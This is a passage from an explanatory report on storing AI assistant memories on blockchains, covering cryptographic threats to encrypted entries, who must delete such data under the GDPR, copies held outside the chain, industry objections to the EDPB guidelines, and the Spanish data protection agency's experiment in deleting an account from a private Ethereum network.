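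They didn't name the algorithms or explain their methods, and they are keeping the exact dates of the discoveries secret. The statement also doesn't specify how much computing power an attack would need, or whether it would let someone read encrypted data, forge signatures or both. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery is valid and concerns algorithms in current use (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*), but it wouldn't name them either.

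Outsiders therefore can't tell whether any encrypted memory is at risk, but there are hints that the problem lies in *public-key* methods such as RSA and elliptic curves, which computers use to agree on keys and sign data. NIST's post-quantum standards replace these methods, but not ciphers such as AES, which encrypt the data itself. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed. He advised people to assume that the problem affects anything that uses RSA or elliptic curves.

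If Prince is right, a note encrypted with AES and a random key may still be safe, as long as the service never protected that key with one of the weaker methods. But services often use public-key methods to send a key to another device or to a doctor. Crypto wallets also generally rely on elliptic curves, so a serious weakness in those curves could expose the wallet's secret key and every memory key derived from it.

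AES isn't immune to attack either. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported a new attack on a version of AES with fewer rounds of scrambling than the real one. The attack affected no system in use. The same project seriously weakened HAWK, a signature method designed to resist quantum computers, so a newer method isn't necessarily safe.

The EDPB recommends an emergency plan for replacing a broken algorithm. A replacement protects new entries but not the encrypted copies that people already have. Tsai also quotes a warning from the US National Security Agency that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to decrypt later. They can download the data on a public blockchain without having to intercept it.

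A perfectly hiding commitment would keep the diagnosis secret even then. However, someone who broke the mathematics behind it could find a second value of *r* and pretend that the user had committed to migraine instead of epilepsy, so the commitment would no longer be good evidence of the diagnosis.

### Who has to delete a memory that the user holds?

A person who wants their personal data deleted has to ask the controller, which the GDPR defines as whoever decides why and how the data are processed. For an ordinary assistant, the controller is normally the AI company. For user-held memory on a blockchain, it could be the company behind the app, the node operators, the user, or several of them together.

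The EDPB identifies the controller by looking at who makes the decisions in practice, regardless of contracts or marketing. A node operator who only checks that entries have the right format may not be a controller, but one who helps decide which entries to include or whether to change the network's rules may be. The EDPB encourages such operators to form a consortium or other legal entity, which would then be the controller. It also prefers permissioned blockchains, where an authority decides who may take part, because responsibility is clearer.

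In a service such as SealedMind, the company chooses the blockchain and decides what its server writes there, so it is probably a controller for those entries, even if the user owns the wallet. A company that only stores encrypted files on the user's instructions is more likely to be a *processor*, which handles data on someone else's behalf. If it uses the memories for its own purposes, such as matching people with similar interests, it becomes a controller for that use.

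The GDPR doesn't apply to individuals who process data for purely personal or household purposes, which should exempt someone who keeps AI memory on a laptop for their own use. According to the GDPR's introductory text, the law still applies to companies that provide the tools for such processing, so a memory service has duties even when its customers are private individuals.

The exemption also has limits for the users themselves. In *Lindqvist* (2003), the EU's Court of Justice held that a Swedish church volunteer's writing about other volunteers on a website wasn't a purely personal activity, because the website made the data accessible to an indefinite number of people. A readable memory on a public blockchain would presumably fall outside the exemption for the same reason. It is less clear whether the exemption would cover an encrypted memory, which anyone can download but only the user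 can read. The EDPB's guidelines don't discuss the exemption.

If someone writes their own diagnosis to a public blockchain without using a company's service, there may be no controller they can ask to remove it. The EDPB calls it a paradox that people can "end up losing control over their data" by using a technology meant to give them more control.

### Memories about other people

AI memories often contain information about people who never agreed to be in them. If Sam's friend tells an assistant that Sam has epilepsy and hasn't told work, the friend controls a memory that contains Sam's diagnosis. The EDPB points out that blockchain entries can contain data about people other than the user, and that the service has to set a time limit for keeping those data too.

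If the friend keeps the memory at home, the personal-use exemption probably applies, and Sam can only ask the friend to delete it. If a company stores it for its own purposes, Sam can demand that the company delete it, but only if Sam finds out about it. A company that can't read its customers' memories may be unable to find the one about Sam. The GDPR generally doesn't require a controller to act on such a request if it can show that it can't identify the person, unless the person provides information that makes this possible.

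Better encryption therefore protects Sam from the company but makes it harder for Sam to get the memory deleted. A service could reduce the problem by running a search on the friend's device, where the text is readable, and asking the friend to remove what it finds, though this would depend on the friend's cooperation.

### Copies that the blockchain doesn't control

Even if the blockchain entry becomes meaningless, the note may survive elsewhere as a summary, an embedding, links in a graph or a backup. The right to erasure applies to personal data in any form. An embedding linked to a user's account is very likely personal data, especially since someone may be able to reconstruct the text from it.

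A blockchain also creates copies of data outside its blocks. *Blockchain and the right to erasure* (2024), a report from Spain's data protection agency (AEPD), lists pending transactions, receipts from programs that run on the chain, and temporary working files. A service that deletes data only from the blocks would miss all of these. The AEPD considers it essential that no participant keeps a leftover or backup copy.

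When a person asks for their data to be deleted, the controller normally also has to tell everyone it gave the data to about the request. A memory service can tell the pharmacy app that fetched the list of medicines, but it can't tell everyone who has downloaded a public blockchain, because it doesn't know who they are.

The AEPD describes how difficult this can be. A Spanish medical centre had accidentally shared a file of sensitive patient records on eMule, a network on which people exchange files directly. A team at the agency used the hashes of the files to find copies. It ordered people within its jurisdiction to delete them, but could only ask those in other countries to do so. Searching by hash also misses altered copies, because changing a single character in the file gives it a new hash.

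If the assistant sent the line about epilepsy to an AI company's model in a prompt, the company may have kept it in its logs or used it for training. Deleting the memory from the user's store doesn't affect those logs or the model. The user has to ask the company separately, and removing one note from a trained model is much harder than deleting a log.

California's right to delete is narrower than the EU's because it applies only to businesses that meet certain thresholds, and only to data they collected from the person who asks. A business may also leave the data in a backup until it next uses or restores that backup.

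### The industry's objections

The blockchain industry strongly disliked the draft guidelines. ADAN, a French industry association, argued that they treated too many technical participants as controllers, ignored how blockchain communities govern themselves, and imposed a right to erasure that is incompatible with blockchains. Others claimed the guidelines would "ban Bitcoin".

In its report on the consultation, the EDPB replied that most critical comments were based on misunderstandings of the GDPR or concerned matters outside the board's powers. It refused to exclude wallet addresses from personal data, to exempt decentralised networks or to declare any particular cryptographic method fully compliant. It still preferred permissioned blockchains. The law firm Slaughter and May, in *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain*, found very few changes from the draft.

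The EDPB now mentions zero-knowledge proofs more positively, listing them among the techniques that can help reduce risks, provided that developers test them carefully and combine them with other safeguards. It also added a footnote stating that event logs, receipts and similar traces can be personal data if they help to identify someone. This matters for services such as SealedMind, which log each use of a memory on-chain.

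The EDPB and ADAN agree that deleting data stored directly on a blockchain may be, in the EDPB's words, "technically impracticable". The EDPB concludes that organisations should keep personal data off blockchains, while ADAN concludes that the rules are wrong. For AI memory, the EDPB has the better argument, because a service can store the text elsewhere and lose very little.

The industry's complaint about wallet addresses is stronger. Every transaction on a typical public blockchain shows an address that nobody can delete. The EDPB wants services to make such addresses anonymous when they no longer need them, but a service can't do that if other people know whose address it is. A strict reading of this requirement would rule out many ordinary uses of public blockchains by private individuals, although the EDPB denies that it is banning them.

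### The Spanish experiment

The AEPD wanted to show that a blockchain can be built to allow deletion. In 2024, it set up a small private network with the official Ethereum software and tried to remove every trace of one user's account.

The network had two *validators*, the nodes that approve new blocks, and both ran on a single Windows computer. The account had sent and received currency, received tokens from one program on the chain and created another. The deletion then took several steps:

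1. The AEPD searched a copy of the data for every place where the account's address appeared, including balances, receipts and the programs' own storage.
2. It replaced the address with a row of identical characters. Ethereum doesn't store a sender's address directly, but anyone can work it out from the signature on a transaction, so the agency overwrote part of the signature too.
3. It built the altered records into a new version of the network's software and installed this on both validators.
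4. Each validator marked its new blocks to show that it accepted the change. Once most of the last five blocks had the mark, both validators replaced the old records with the altered ones.

Before the deletion, a program for viewing the blockchain showed all 19 transactions. Afterwards it showed 14 and could no longer read the five that involved the user. It showed the account's balance as zero, as it does for an account that has never existed.

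The AEPD didn't repair the old hashes, which no longer matched the altered blocks. The network kept running because nodes don't constantly recheck old blocks. The altered software also made the nodes accept this particular mismatch.

The biggest change was to the network's governance. Normally, participants share an understanding that nobody rewrites old blocks. The AEPD replaced this with a 12-task procedure for rewriting them. Somebody has to receive each request, check that it is genuine, decide whether to grant it, prepare the new software and record the decision. The node operators then have to check the new version, install it and delete their old copies. In the experiment, one person did all the central work. The AEPD suggests that a larger network could divide it among several organisations or let participants vote.

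This makes deletion possible, but it also lets a majority of validators change past records. A user who wanted a blockchain to prove which permissions they gave a doctor would have to trust those validators not to alter the record for other reasons. For many memory services, an ordinary database with a signed log would then be simpler. The EDPB recommends other tools for anyone who doesn't need a blockchain's strong protection against changes.

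The AEPD describes its work as a laboratory test, not a product. The test did not cover the user's funds, so anyone who asked for deletion would first have to move them to another account.

The GDPR's deadlines would be hard for a large public network to meet. A controller has one month to respond to a request, or three if the case is complex. The AEPD proposes handling requests in batches, which would mean four to 12 software changes a year. Ethereum has made comparable changes one to three times a year, and its developers usually discuss them at length.

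Thousands of independent operators would also have to cooperate. The AEPD cites the case of Ethereum, where an attacker exploited a program called the DAO and caused losses of millions. Most participants switched to new software that reversed the effects, but some refused and kept using the old version, which still exists as a separate blockchain called Ethereum Classic. If a public network split in the same way over a deletion request, the note about the epilepsy would remain on the chain of those who refused.
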